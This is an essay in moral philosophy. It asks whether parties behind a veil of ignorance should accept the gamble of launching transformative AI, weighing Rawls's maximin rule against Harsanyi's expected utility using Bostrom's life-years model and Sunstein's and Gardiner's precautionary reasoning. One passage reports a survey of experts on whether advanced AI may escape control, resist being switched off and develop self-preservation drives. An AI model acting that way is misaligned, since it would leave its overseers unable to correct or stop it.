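# Maximin and Expected Utility Behind a Veil of Ignorance: Should Humanity Gamble on Transformative AI?

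## What is the veil of ignorance, and what gamble is put to the people behind it?

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in moral and political philosophy for judging whether an arrangement is fair by considering what people would choose for their society if they did not know which place in it was theirs. The American philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), though the economist John Harsanyi had published a version in 1953. Both thought such a choice could show what justice or morality requires, but they disagreed about how a sensible person would make it. Rawls held that people would choose the society whose worst position was best, while Harsanyi held that they would choose the one with the best average prospect.

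Harsanyi thought that in most everyday situations the two approaches would favor similar policies. They favor different choices when an option combines a chance of catastrophe with a chance of something very good. Transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake medicine, work and the economy, may be such an option, since some of the people who expect the most from it also think it could kill everyone.

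### The original position

Suppose four friends rent a flat with one large sunny room, two ordinary ones and a box room. If they pick rooms before discussing the rent, the friend in the sunny room will find reasons for splitting the rent equally. They can prevent this by setting a rent for each room and then drawing lots, since nobody can tilt the split in her own favour without knowing which room she will get.

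Rawls applied the same thought to a whole society. He imagined people meeting behind a veil of ignorance to agree on the basic principles by which they will live together, and he called this situation the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these people, or parties, do not know their class, race, gender, intelligence, strength, religion or values. Rawls also kept from them the particulars of their society, such as its history, population and wealth. They do have general knowledge of economics, psychology, biology and the other sciences. Each party tries to do as well as she can for herself, and neither envies the others nor wishes to benefit them. Their ignorance makes their choice impartial, since someone who might turn out to be anyone has a selfish reason to care how everyone fares.

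Harsanyi's veil is thinner, because his chooser knows everyone's circumstances and desires, just not which person she is. Harsanyi (1975) wrote in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that in a society of n people, she should choose as if she had the same probability, 1/n, of taking each person's place. This is the equal-chance assumption. Rawls accepted that equal chances would be the reasonable ones to use if a party used probabilities at all, but he objected to using any probability that did not rest on evidence.

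The two versions also differ in scope. Rawls designed the original position for choosing the principles behind a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and system of property. A decision about one technology is much more specific, so his version has to be extended to cover it. Harsanyi meant his version for any social arrangement or practice, so it can be applied to the AI question largely unchanged.

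### Two rules for choosing

A party behind either veil still needs a way of comparing her options. Let u(a, s) be the utility of option a in situation s, that is, a number for how good the result is for the person who gets it. Maximin is the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best, whatever the probabilities. A party who follows it looks for the option with the highest value of

min<sub>s</sub> u(a, s).

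Expected utility is the sum of the values of an option's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Writing q(s) for the probability of situation s, a party who follows this rule looks for the option with the highest value of

Σ<sub>s</sub> q(s) · u(a, s).

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, describe expected utility theory as the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

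Lara Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) applies both rules to a worker who has a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility and could leave it for a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing, which would leave her scraping by in an unpleasant job (utility 1). It has a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of doing very well (6) and a 1 per cent chance of doing amazingly well (7). The expected utility of leaving is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, so by that rule she should leave, though only narrowly. By maximin she should stay, because the worst outcome is 1 at the start-up and 4 in her present job. Cutting the chance of failure to one in a million would greatly improve the start-up's expected utility but would not change the maximin verdict.

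In Harsanyi's own example, someone living in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, maximin requires her to stay, however safe the flight and however much she wants the Chicago job. Harsanyi thought this plainly irrational, and added that by the same reasoning nobody could ever cross a street.

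This objection is hard to answer if maximin is meant as a rule for daily life, but Daskal (2015) points out in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that Rawls did not advocate using maximin generally. He thought it suited choices that met certain special conditions. Whether a choice about AI meets those conditions is a separate question.

### The gamble

The choice about AI has the same structure as the choice about the Chicago job, except that everyone is on the plane. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a version of this choice, between never launching superintelligent AI and launching it at once. If humanity never launches it, each living person has 40 more good years. If humanity launches it, everyone either dies immediately, with probability p, or has B more years, with probability 1 − p.

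| | If the technology would prove lethal (probability p) | If it would turn out well (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Forgoing | 40 years each | 40 years each |
| The gamble | 0 years each | B years each |

The figure of 40 is Bostrom's rounding of the gap between global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and the median age of people now alive, a little over 30. For B he mainly uses 1,400. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any given year, and if advanced medicine could keep everyone at that level permanently, the average person would live about another 1,400 years. He also considers a much more modest success, in which ageing remains unsolved and B is 60. Readers who find 1,400 years implausible can use 60 instead, since the structure of the choice is the same.

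Years stand in for utility here only for simplicity. If utility were literally years of life, a future of 1,400 years would be exactly 35 times as good as one of 40, and a coin flip between doubling one's remaining years and dying immediately would be exactly as good as not flipping. Bostrom observes that few people would accept that coin flip. Most people seem to value ten extra years more when they would otherwise have thirty than when they would otherwise have 1,390, and simply adding up years ignores this difference. It also ignores how good the years are. The zero in the table is another simplification, since it represents the loss of each person's remaining life and leaves out anything bad about the end of the species itself.

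The row for forgoing makes that choice look safer than it is, because the standard gamble leaves out background risks of extinction and treats the 40 years as secure. Bostrom insists that a world without superintelligence is itself dangerous, with about 170,000 people dying every day and some risk of extinction from other causes. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky bypass operation.

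### Not knowing who one is, and not knowing what will happen

A party facing this gamble does not know who she is or whether the technology would kill everyone. She may be a schoolchild in Lagos or a retired dentist in Osaka. Her ignorance of her identity is imposed artificially, for fairness, and would end if someone lifted the veil. She would still not know whether the technology would kill everyone, because the people outside the veil do not know either.

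Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, separate "identity lotteries", the accidents of birth that an impartial observer imagines facing, from "outcome lotteries", the real risks that people face during their lives. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic looks the same. Buchak makes the parallel explicit by turning her start-up example into a social policy, with shares of the population in place of probabilities. Under this policy, 20 per cent of people scrape by, 50 per cent get along, 29 per cent do very well and 1 per cent do amazingly well. The average utility of that society is 4.01, the same as the expected utility of the start-up, and its worst-off members are at 1.

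Treating identity lotteries and outcome lotteries as interchangeable is still a substantive assumption. Grant and colleagues show that an observer who is indifferent between facing a risk in one form or the other must ignore both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk, and then arrives at Harsanyi's utilitarianism. An observer who distinguishes the two might, for instance, readily accept a risk that everyone actually runs but refuse an arrangement that assigns the same bad outcome to a fixed share of the population.

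Rawls and Harsanyi argued mainly about choosing without knowing who you will be. They typically asked how to divide income, education or medicine among people in different positions, and assumed that each set of institutions would produce a more or less predictable spread of positions. Buchak likewise assumes, in the social half of her comparison, that there is no risk about what a policy will bring. The AI gamble adds risk about what will happen to society as a whole.

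It also makes ignorance of identity matter less. Suppose for now that all n people are alike, each with 40 years ahead. A party with a 1/n chance of being each of them has an expected (1 − p) × B years if humanity takes the gamble and 40 if it does not. Each person has those same prospects with the veil lifted, so nobody has a private interest for the veil to hide. In a dispute over income, by contrast, the rich and the poor want different things as soon as they learn who they are, and the veil stops them from bargaining with that knowledge.

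The standard gamble also differs from Rawls's setting in who bears the worst outcome. In *What is the general Welfare?*, the economist Charles Manski (2025) notes that Harsanyi's procedure treats people equally ex ante, in their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, but gives no guarantee against extreme inequality ex post, in how people actually end up. Maximin does guard against extreme deprivation ex post. Much of its appeal in Rawls's setting comes from the thought of a person stuck at the bottom of a society in which others prosper, who can fairly ask why the rules favour those others. No one is in that position in the standard gamble, because either everyone dies or everyone gains. The worst outcome is no less bad for being shared, but a defence of maximin here has to rest on how bad that outcome is, not on the complaint of people whom others have left behind.

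The veil still matters to some extent because real people differ in what they stand to lose and gain, and a vote among people who knew their age and wealth would partly measure those differences. For the same possible prize, a woman of 85 would risk perhaps six remaining years, while a boy of ten would risk about seventy. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, and that people whose lives are poor or miserable could rationally accept a higher risk of death for a chance at something far better. People who are young, healthy and comfortable have reason to be more cautious. These differences are not clear-cut, since a grandmother may prefer delay for her grandchildren's sake.

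Behind the veil, a party has to weigh all these positions without knowing which is hers. How much she knows about the population depends on the thickness of the veil. Harsanyi's chooser knows how many people are 85 and how many are ten, while Rawls's party does not even know whether her population is young or old.

### How the dispute unfolded

Harsanyi's short note *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) was his first publication, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. It sketches the argument from an impartial observer in a few lines, as Mongin and Pivato (2016) remark in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. He published a fuller paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, in 1955. In both, he set out to build a measure of social welfare from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s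 theory of rational choice under risk. The economist William Vickrey had published a similar idea in 1945, and Harsanyi later said he had worked independently of it.

Rawls first appealed to such a position, in rudimentary form, in a 1957 paper, "Justice as Fairness", and published the full theory in 1971. By then his decision rule, maximin, had fallen out of favour. According to Harsanyi, maximin and related rules were the prevailing view of choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, until most theorists turned towards expected utility because those rules had paradoxical results.

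Harsanyi's 1975 critique, the source of the Chicago example, was a review of Rawls's book. In it he called the original position "a potentially very powerful analytical tool" and reminded readers that he had used the idea, though not the name, before Rawls. He objected to the rule that Rawls had attached to it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who side with Harsanyi, list a 1974 paper as Rawls's response, so the reply is dated earlier than the published critique.

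Neither man was writing about a choice that could end the human race, and applying their dispute to such a choice raises three questions. The first is which rule suits a party who may lose everything, along with everyone else, and who may have no reliable figure for p. The second is what that rule permits, in particular its risk cut-off, the highest probability of extinction at which a party following it would still take the gamble. The third is who is behind the veil. The table counts only people now alive, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

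## Why did Rawls choose maximin, and does the AI gamble meet his conditions?

In a late restatement of his theory, Rawls wrote that he and Harsanyi had always agreed that maximin was irrational as a general rule for taking risks. He defended it for one unusual choice, so whether it suits the AI gamble depends on how far the gamble shares that choice's features.

### What Rawls used the rule for

Rawls proposed two principles for a society's main institutions, which together he called its basic structure. One gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience. The other includes the difference principle, which allows inequalities in income and wealth only where they benefit the worst off. He compared this pair with the principle of average utility, under which a society arranges its institutions to maximize its members' average welfare.

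The principle of average utility might require a society to restrict the worship of a small sect if enough other people gained from the restriction. A party does not know whether she belongs to the sect, so if she accepts the principle hoping to be in the majority, she stakes her freedom of conscience on a guess. Rawls thought that anyone willing to do this did not understand what religious conviction means to those who have it.

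The parties cannot compare societies by utility in the ordinary sense, because they do not know what they value. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls has them compare shares of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which help with almost any plan of life. A monk and a racing driver want very different lives, but both can use freedom and some money. Extinction is easy to assess by this measure, since the dead have no liberties or income, but the gains in the AI gamble are harder to assess, because a list of useful goods does not settle how much another thousand years of using them is worth.

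"Maximin" also has two meanings in this debate. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguished a criterion of equity, which judges a distribution by how its worst-off members fare, from the rule for choice under uncertainty, which judges an option by its worst outcome. He called them "two very different things" and gave reasons for the first that did not depend on the second. For example, a finance minister can set taxes to benefit the poorest without being cautious about anything else. In his later restatement, Rawls added that the rule for uncertainty strongly supports equal liberties but only weakly supports the difference principle, and he called his failure to explain this in 1971 a serious fault.

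So someone can consistently think that economic institutions should favour the worst off and accept a gamble in which everyone shares the same fate. To justify refusing the gamble, she would need a separate argument for caution under uncertainty, and Rawls gave one only for certain conditions.

### The three conditions

In section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls illustrated maximin with a choice between three options whose results depend on circumstances the chooser cannot control. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

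| | Circumstance A | Circumstance B | Circumstance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Option 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects option 3 because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the others could lose $700 or $800. If the three circumstances were equally likely, option 3 would also have the best average, at about $633 against $433 for each of the others. But if circumstance C is very likely, option 2 has a much higher average than option 3, and maximin still rules it out.

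Rawls called maximin an "unusual rule" and borrowed from the economist William Fellner three features of a situation that make it plausible:

1. The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
2. She cares very little about what she might gain above the level that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Rawls designed the original position to meet all three conditions. The veil hides almost everything a party could use to estimate probabilities, and her general knowledge is not enough to estimate them either. Recorded history contains more aristocracies and dictatorships than democracies, but Rawls denied that she could infer from this how likely her own society was to be democratic. Equal liberties and a decent share of goods already give her a satisfactory life, so she has little reason to risk them for more wealth. Persecution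 or the loss of political rights would be intolerable.

Rawls first said that the three features work best in combination, but later said that they need not all hold fully. If the bad outcomes are altogether intolerable and the guaranteed level is reasonably satisfactory, he thought it enough that probabilities are somewhat unreliable. Buchak similarly argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that risk avoidance is a better basis for such reasoning than dislike of unknown probabilities. A Rawlsian case against the gamble could therefore hold even if we had a rough estimate of p. It would weaken it more if the life we could guarantee without the technology turned out to be unsatisfactory.

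### How well anyone knows the probability

Rawls could stipulate that his parties lack probabilities, but we can't stipulate this about AI, because the veil doesn't hide general science. A party behind it would have any reliable evidence that researchers had found about how highly capable AI systems behave, so she would be no more ignorant of p than anyone else.

Uncertainty about p is currently deep. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. In a large survey of researchers by AI Impacts, roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. These figures are imperfect guides to p, because even an existential catastrophe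 need not kill everyone.

To understand the disagreement, Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics, and found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks. People with the first outlook see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People with the second outlook see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 35 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge.

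The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. Of all respondents, 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as staying in operation. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Only about one in ten of the people invited took part, and about ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship where Field did the work, so the survey is better evidence of what experts disagree about than of how many take each side.

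A spread from zero to 99 per cent does not by itself show that there are no probabilities to use. If two doctors give a patient very different prognoses and only one has looked at the scan, the patient still has a good estimate. Rawls's test was whether a probability rests on established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world, and whether people agree on a figure does not settle whether it passes. Many of the disagreements that Field found concern how AI systems will work, which researchers can investigate, and some will look different as the technology changes. For example, 42 per cent of respondents agreed that human-beating AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, a forecast that new systems could quickly overturn.

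The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more pessimistic about the figures. In *We simply do not know* (2024), he relies on Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Earlier inventions did not produce such harm, but the economist John Maynard Keynes thought it a mistake to assume that the future would resemble the past simply because people had no better information. Sunstein also borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

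Many economists reply that uncertainty in Knight's sense does not exist. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors' behaviour around cars and strange noises also implies probabilities, though the dogs may have no idea how dangerous the noises are. This is a good answer to the claim that probabilities implied by behaviour must reflect knowledge, but it is less help to a party who has to decide. Even if she declines to name a number, whichever option she picks, she acts like an expected-utility maximiser who thinks p is above or below some level.

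Sunstein's idea of bounded uncertainty is more useful. Under bounded uncertainty, people know only that a probability lies between two limits. This is practically ordinary risk if the limits are 1.99 and 2 per cent, but close to complete uncertainty if they are 1 and 99 per cent. The width matters because a party may not need an exact figure to decide. Suppose that success would give everyone 60 more years instead of 40, and that she cares only about the number of years. The gamble then gives her a longer expected life whenever p is below one third. She can therefore decide if she is confident that p lies between 1 and 10 per cent, but not if she knows only that it lies between 1 and 99 per cent.

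Taken at face value, the published estimates put her closer to the second situation. She could narrow the range by discounting the extremes, but she would need a good reason to, and the dispute is largely about which reasons are good. Rawls's condition about probabilities seems to hold to a considerable degree now, but it is the condition most likely to weaken, because further research could narrow the range.

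### Whether the gains matter

Rawls asked what a person could hope to gain by risking her basic liberties when a satisfactory alternative was available. The only gain he considered was more material means to her ends, and he thought that a poor reason to take the risk. If the main benefit of transformative AI were more consumption, his reasoning would apply well to the AI gamble. People who already have a decent home and enough to eat might enjoy a larger house and longer holidays, but it would be strange to risk everyone's life for these.

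Medicine is different. A man of 45 with motor neurone disease has perhaps two years to live. Without a cure he has no satisfactory minimum, so a cure would not be a gain on top of one. A party behind the veil may turn out to be this man, and otherwise she will probably die of something else that medicine cannot yet treat. Most of Bostrom's 1,400 years would come from preventing such deaths. To care very little about these gains, she would have to care very little whether she died at 75 or went on living in good health.

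Some people think that a life of normal length contains most of what is worth having, and that extra centuries would add little. If they are right, the gains are limited and Rawls's condition comes closer to holding. A party should also count only the cures that the gamble would add, since ordinary medical research would continue without it. Neither point shows that the remaining gains are trivial. For the man with motor neurone disease, the question is whether ordinary research would produce a cure within two years.

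Rawls conceded that following maximin is irrational when the possible gains from gambling are large enough. He described a series of choices between two options. One pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. When n is 2, the first option could pay 2, while the second guarantees a half and could pay 1, so caution seems reasonable. When n is a million, the first option could pay a million, while the second guarantees only a millionth and pays at most 1. Maximin still selects the second option, which Rawls said becomes irrational at some point in the series.

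Rawls argued that such choices do not arise when people choose the basic structure of a society. In a society with equal liberties and open positions, he thought, the prospects of the better off cannot keep improving without some benefit to the worst off. Nothing similar limits the prize in the AI gamble, which might be 60 years, 1,400 years or many more. The parallel is not exact, because the guaranteed 40 years do not shrink as the prize grows. But people may really face this gamble, so a defender of maximin cannot dismiss it as an abstract possibility, the way Rawls dismissed his series.

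### What forgoing guarantees

Rawls's condition about outcomes that one could hardly accept is comparative. The worst outcome of the rejected option has to fall far below what the cautious option guarantees, and the guaranteed level has to be satisfactory. Extinction looks like the clearest possible case of such an outcome, but the AI gamble meets the condition only if forgoing it guarantees a satisfactory future.

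The gamble is frightening because it could kill everyone now alive. They will all die anyway if humanity forgoes the technology, but it matters when they die. A girl of ten who lives to 75 has time to grow up, fall in love, work and perhaps raise children, all of which she would miss if she died at ten. For most people, the difference between dying now and dying in several decades is easily large enough to satisfy Rawls.

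The difference between forgoing transformative AI and extinction is much smaller for those with the least time left. The standard gamble assumes that everyone has 40 years left if humanity forgoes AI, but real populations include people who will die tomorrow. If a party judges the worst individual position by remaining years, forgoing offers her one more day than extinction does. Measuring whole lifetimes instead does not make the difference large, because some babies die within hours of birth even without transformative AI.

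Rawls would have resisted this way of identifying the worst position. His parties compare the lifetime prospects of representative members of social groups, not those of the unluckiest individual. By his measure, the worst-off group if humanity forgoes AI might be the very poor. They still have decades of life to lose, so extinction would again fall far below the guaranteed level. A party therefore has to decide who counts as worst off before she can tell whether the gamble meets this condition. When the decision is about medicine, it is not obvious that she should judge people who are about to die by the average prospects of their group.

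The present also falls short of the guaranteed minimum that Rawls had in mind. The level he thought satisfactory was the position of the least advantaged people in a society that fully realised his two principles. Forgoing AI does not guarantee that level, since a party might find herself in a refugee camp or under a dictatorship. Rawls accepted that people sometimes cannot avoid risking their basic freedoms, but he argued that parties in the original position can, because his principles are available as a safe alternative. Humanity could forgo AI and also reform its institutions, whereas extinction would end any hope of reform. But maximin gives no weight to a chance of reform, because it ranks options only by their worst outcomes.

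Rawls also supported caution with an argument he called the strains of commitment. The parties are making a lasting agreement, so they should agree only to what they could honestly keep to in whatever position they turn out to occupy. A believer, for example, could hardly remain loyal to principles under which her neighbours had banned her religion for their own benefit. This argument gives less support to caution about AI than it did in Rawls's case. If the gamble goes badly, nobody is left who has to keep to the agreement. If humanity forgoes the gamble, a dying woman has to go on supporting a policy that may have denied her a cure. People who dread the technology would also face a strain while they waited to learn the gamble's outcome, but hers might well be the heaviest and longest. Still, the fact that the dead do not have to live with a decision does not justify risking their lives.

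### Gardiner's rule for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental disasters. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he defends a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harms even when the science is uncertain. His version recommends acting to avoid the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold.

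Sunstein quotes the example Gardiner uses to introduce the idea. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B seems the sensible choice, since an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. Sunstein adds that A might be better if the $100 were practically certain and B would almost surely get you the slap.

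Gardiner also requires that the threat be realistic. Otherwise, anyone could block any activity by inventing a catastrophe it might cause. Extinction from AI appears to meet this requirement. In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents, including many who did not expect a catastrophe, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This makes the possibility of extinction hard to dismiss as fanciful, though it does not show that extinction is likely.

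Gardiner thought that climate change met the remaining conditions. The climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, was said to be manageable within the world economy. The comparison with AI fails when declining a system would mean losing something people care a great deal about. Gardiner's principle gives good grounds for declining a dangerous system whose main use is to make advertising more effective, but it does not clearly apply to one that might cure most diseases.

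Sunstein discusses the objection that the principle is trivial. On this objection, people don't need a philosophical principle to know that they should give up something they hardly value, such as one dollar, to remove the possibility of a catastrophe. In real disputes precautions are expensive, so the principle does not apply. Sunstein thinks even Gardiner's main example fails, because following maximin on climate change would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty.

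A defender of Gardiner could reply that the easy cases are harder in practice. Governments and companies often neglect a danger because its probability is unknown, while the cost of a precaution, however small, appears in this year's budget. A principle that rules out this excuse has some use. It would justify many cheap precautions in developing AI, though it would not settle whether to forgo the technology.

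Gardiner also applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and Sunstein remarks that this now looks badly out of date. Someone with a full refrigerator may care very little about a cheaper source of food, but someone who is malnourished cares a lot. The veil should correct for this difference, since a party does not know which of them she is. But the philosophers and regulators who imagine themselves behind it are mostly well fed, so they may underestimate how much the gains matter to others.

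Other critics doubt that one rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation does better. These practices are an attractive model of everyday caution. A captain in fog can slow down and listen without abandoning the voyage, and AI developers might likewise find options between launching at once and never launching. But the captain slows down expecting to learn of a danger in time to turn, so such practices are less reassuring if the first clear sign of danger might come too late.

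The precautionary principle also faces a formal difficulty. The philosopher Peterson showed that certain precise versions of it conflict with other criteria for making decisions. Some defenders replied that his results did not cover the cases where they wanted to use the principle, such as those with no usable probabilities. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends the results to these cases, so the conflict remains even when p is unknown. A defender can still give up one of the other criteria, but must then justify giving up that one. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, drops the strong form of the principle but keeps its emphasis on disaster by giving worse outcomes extra weight while still counting what precautions cost.

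### When regulators should use maximin

Sunstein defends maximin against a complaint economists have made since the 1970s, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it. Richard Musgrave, for example, thought people would accept a somewhat lower floor for a chance of larger gains. Buchak's paper on the veil likewise treats maximin as the extreme case of avoiding risk, in which a benefit counts for nothing unless it is certain. Sunstein replies that the complaint assumes the chooser has probabilities to work with. If she has none, her caution does not reveal an extreme attitude to risk. Rawls instead replied that his parties act as trustees for other people's most basic interests, and that a trustee can be very careful with someone else's liberty without being timid by nature.

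Sunstein accepts that his reply is weaker when people know the limits of a probability. If p lay somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, maximin would still forbid the gamble, and the economists' complaint would still be nearly as strong. His defence therefore works best for someone who thinks she can learn almost nothing from the experts' figures. Someone who trusts even a loose upper limit and still uses maximin has to explain why the size of that limit shouldn't matter.

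He argues that regulators who lack probabilities should not follow maximin before asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin selects the first. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, that seems right. If it is a minor inconvenience, while the difference between 10 and 15 is large, the second option looks better, even though nobody knows the probabilities.

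Sunstein also points out that strict maximin could ruin a society that faced many dangers. Such a society might face ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability and ten lesser but serious harms, some of them 90 per cent likely. If it spent whatever it took to prevent the first catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the harms that were almost sure to happen. Forgoing AI could involve a similar sacrifice, because it would protect people from a disaster of unknown probability but might leave them with diseases that will certainly kill many of them.

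Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, when the options' potential gains do not differ hugely, and when caution does not cause extremely significant losses. The AI gamble meets the first condition for anyone with decades to live, but if the medical hopes are realistic, it does not meet the other two. By his test, then, maximin is a doubtful guide to choosing between launching the technology and giving it up for good.

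Sunstein nevertheless thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". Such measures could mean delaying the technology rather than renouncing it permanently, while researchers tried to turn uncertainty about p into something closer to ordinary risk. Sunstein notes that American regulatory guidance in force until 2023 allowed agencies to defer decisions for similar reasons, while warning that delay has drawbacks of its own. With AI, those would include the deaths of people whom an earlier success would have saved.

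One can object that Sunstein's comparison of gains and losses tacitly reintroduces probabilities. A possible gain of 15 should count against a possible loss of 6 only if the gain has some real chance of occurring. Treating the two as comparable comes close to assuming that they are equally likely, which Sunstein elsewhere rejects as arbitrary. He could answer by extending Gardiner's requirement of realism to good outcomes as well as bad ones, so that regulators compare only outcomes they have some reason to take seriously. That is enough when the stakes on one side are small, but in the AI gamble they are enormous on both sides. For the hardest cases, Sunstein says that no simple rule is defensible and that people have to use their judgement.

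## What does maximin recommend when every option carries some risk of extinction?

A simple maximin argument for declining the AI gamble is that extinction is the worst possible outcome and only the gamble risks it. This argument assumes that the party choosing knows what to compare, but "the worst outcome" could mean either the worst fate that could befall anyone or the prospects of whoever is worst off today. It also assumes that humanity could not go extinct in some other way without transformative AI.

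### Two ways of finding the worst position

Suppose some people are dying and the rest are healthy. If humanity doesn't develop the technology, the dying have 2 years left and the healthy have 50. If humanity takes the gamble, everyone has either 60 more years or none.

| Years remaining | Forgoing | The gamble, if the technology proves lethal (probability p) | The gamble, if it turns out well (probability 1 − p) |
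|---|---|---|---|
| The dying | 2 | 0 | 60 |
| The healthy | 50 | 0 | 60 |

The most literal way to apply maximin, which can be called worst-case maximin, is to compare the lowest number anywhere under each option. That number is 2 for forgoing and 0 for the gamble, so worst-case maximin recommends forgoing whatever p is.

A party could instead ask what the worst-placed person can expect. Under forgoing, that person is one of the dying and has 2 years. Under the gamble everyone is placed alike, and each person can expect 60 × (1 − p) years. The gamble is better for the worst placed whenever

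60 × (1 − p) > 2,

which means whenever p is below 1 − 2/60, or about 97 per cent. (Bostrom's life-expectancy model happens to give a similar figure, but from different numbers and without any special concern for the worst off.) So the same rule, applied to the same table, either forbids the gamble at any risk or permits it at almost any.

The second calculation judges the options ex ante: it reads along each row to work out that person's prospects, then compares people. An ex post calculation reads down each column instead. In *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, Mongin and Pivato (2021) extend Rawls's maximin to cases where society does not know what each person will receive. They find that it splits into an ex ante and an ex post form, and compare how well each serves equality.

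Judging ex post and judging ex ante can set the same limit on acceptable risk here, because everyone who takes the gamble shares one fate. A party who judges ex post looks at the worst-off person in each column, who has 2 years under forgoing, 0 if the technology proves lethal and 60 if it turns out well. If she then weights the last two figures by their probabilities, she again gets 60 × (1 − p), and the same limit of 97 per cent. Worst-case maximin also looks at final outcomes, but it forbids the gamble because it ignores p.

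Ex ante and ex post judgements differ when a policy is sure to have victims. Imagine a technology that would certainly kill half the population, chosen at random, and give the other half 60 years of life. Each person can expect 30 years, the same as from a coin flip between killing everyone and giving everyone 60 years, so a party who judges ex ante is indifferent between them. Ex post, the first technology always leaves someone with nothing, while the coin flip does so only half the time. Concern for whoever ends up worst off therefore favours the coin flip, though many people would find it much more frightening because it might leave no survivors.

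In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend the ex post approach for choices between slightly improving each person's prospects and greatly improving the outcome for those who end up worst off. Their real-world example is a 2009 decision about mammograms by an American health task force. A policy-maker who could see the future would know which women would fare badly, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose as she would with that knowledge. Their advice is harder to apply to the AI gamble. With full information, a party would launch the technology if it was safe and forgo it if it was lethal, so imagining herself fully informed does not tell her what to do while she is ignorant.

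Each version of maximin has an unwelcome consequence. If p is 1 per cent, the gamble gives everyone an expected 59.4 years of life, more than either the healthy or the dying can expect if humanity forgoes it. Worst-case maximin still forbids the gamble, as it does at every risk below one in six, even though going ahead at any of those risks would give everyone a longer expected life. Ex ante maximin avoids this problem because if everyone's expectation rises, so does the lowest.

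Ex ante maximin is a bad rule when p is high. At a risk of 90 per cent, the gamble gives everyone 6 expected years of life. Each dying person gains 4 years and each healthy person loses 44, yet the rule recommends going ahead, even if only one person on Earth is dying. Its recommendation also depends on who would receive the benefits. If even one dying person would be too poor or too remote to get the cure, her expectation falls from 2 years to 2 × (1 − p), and the rule recommends forgoing the gamble, however small p is.

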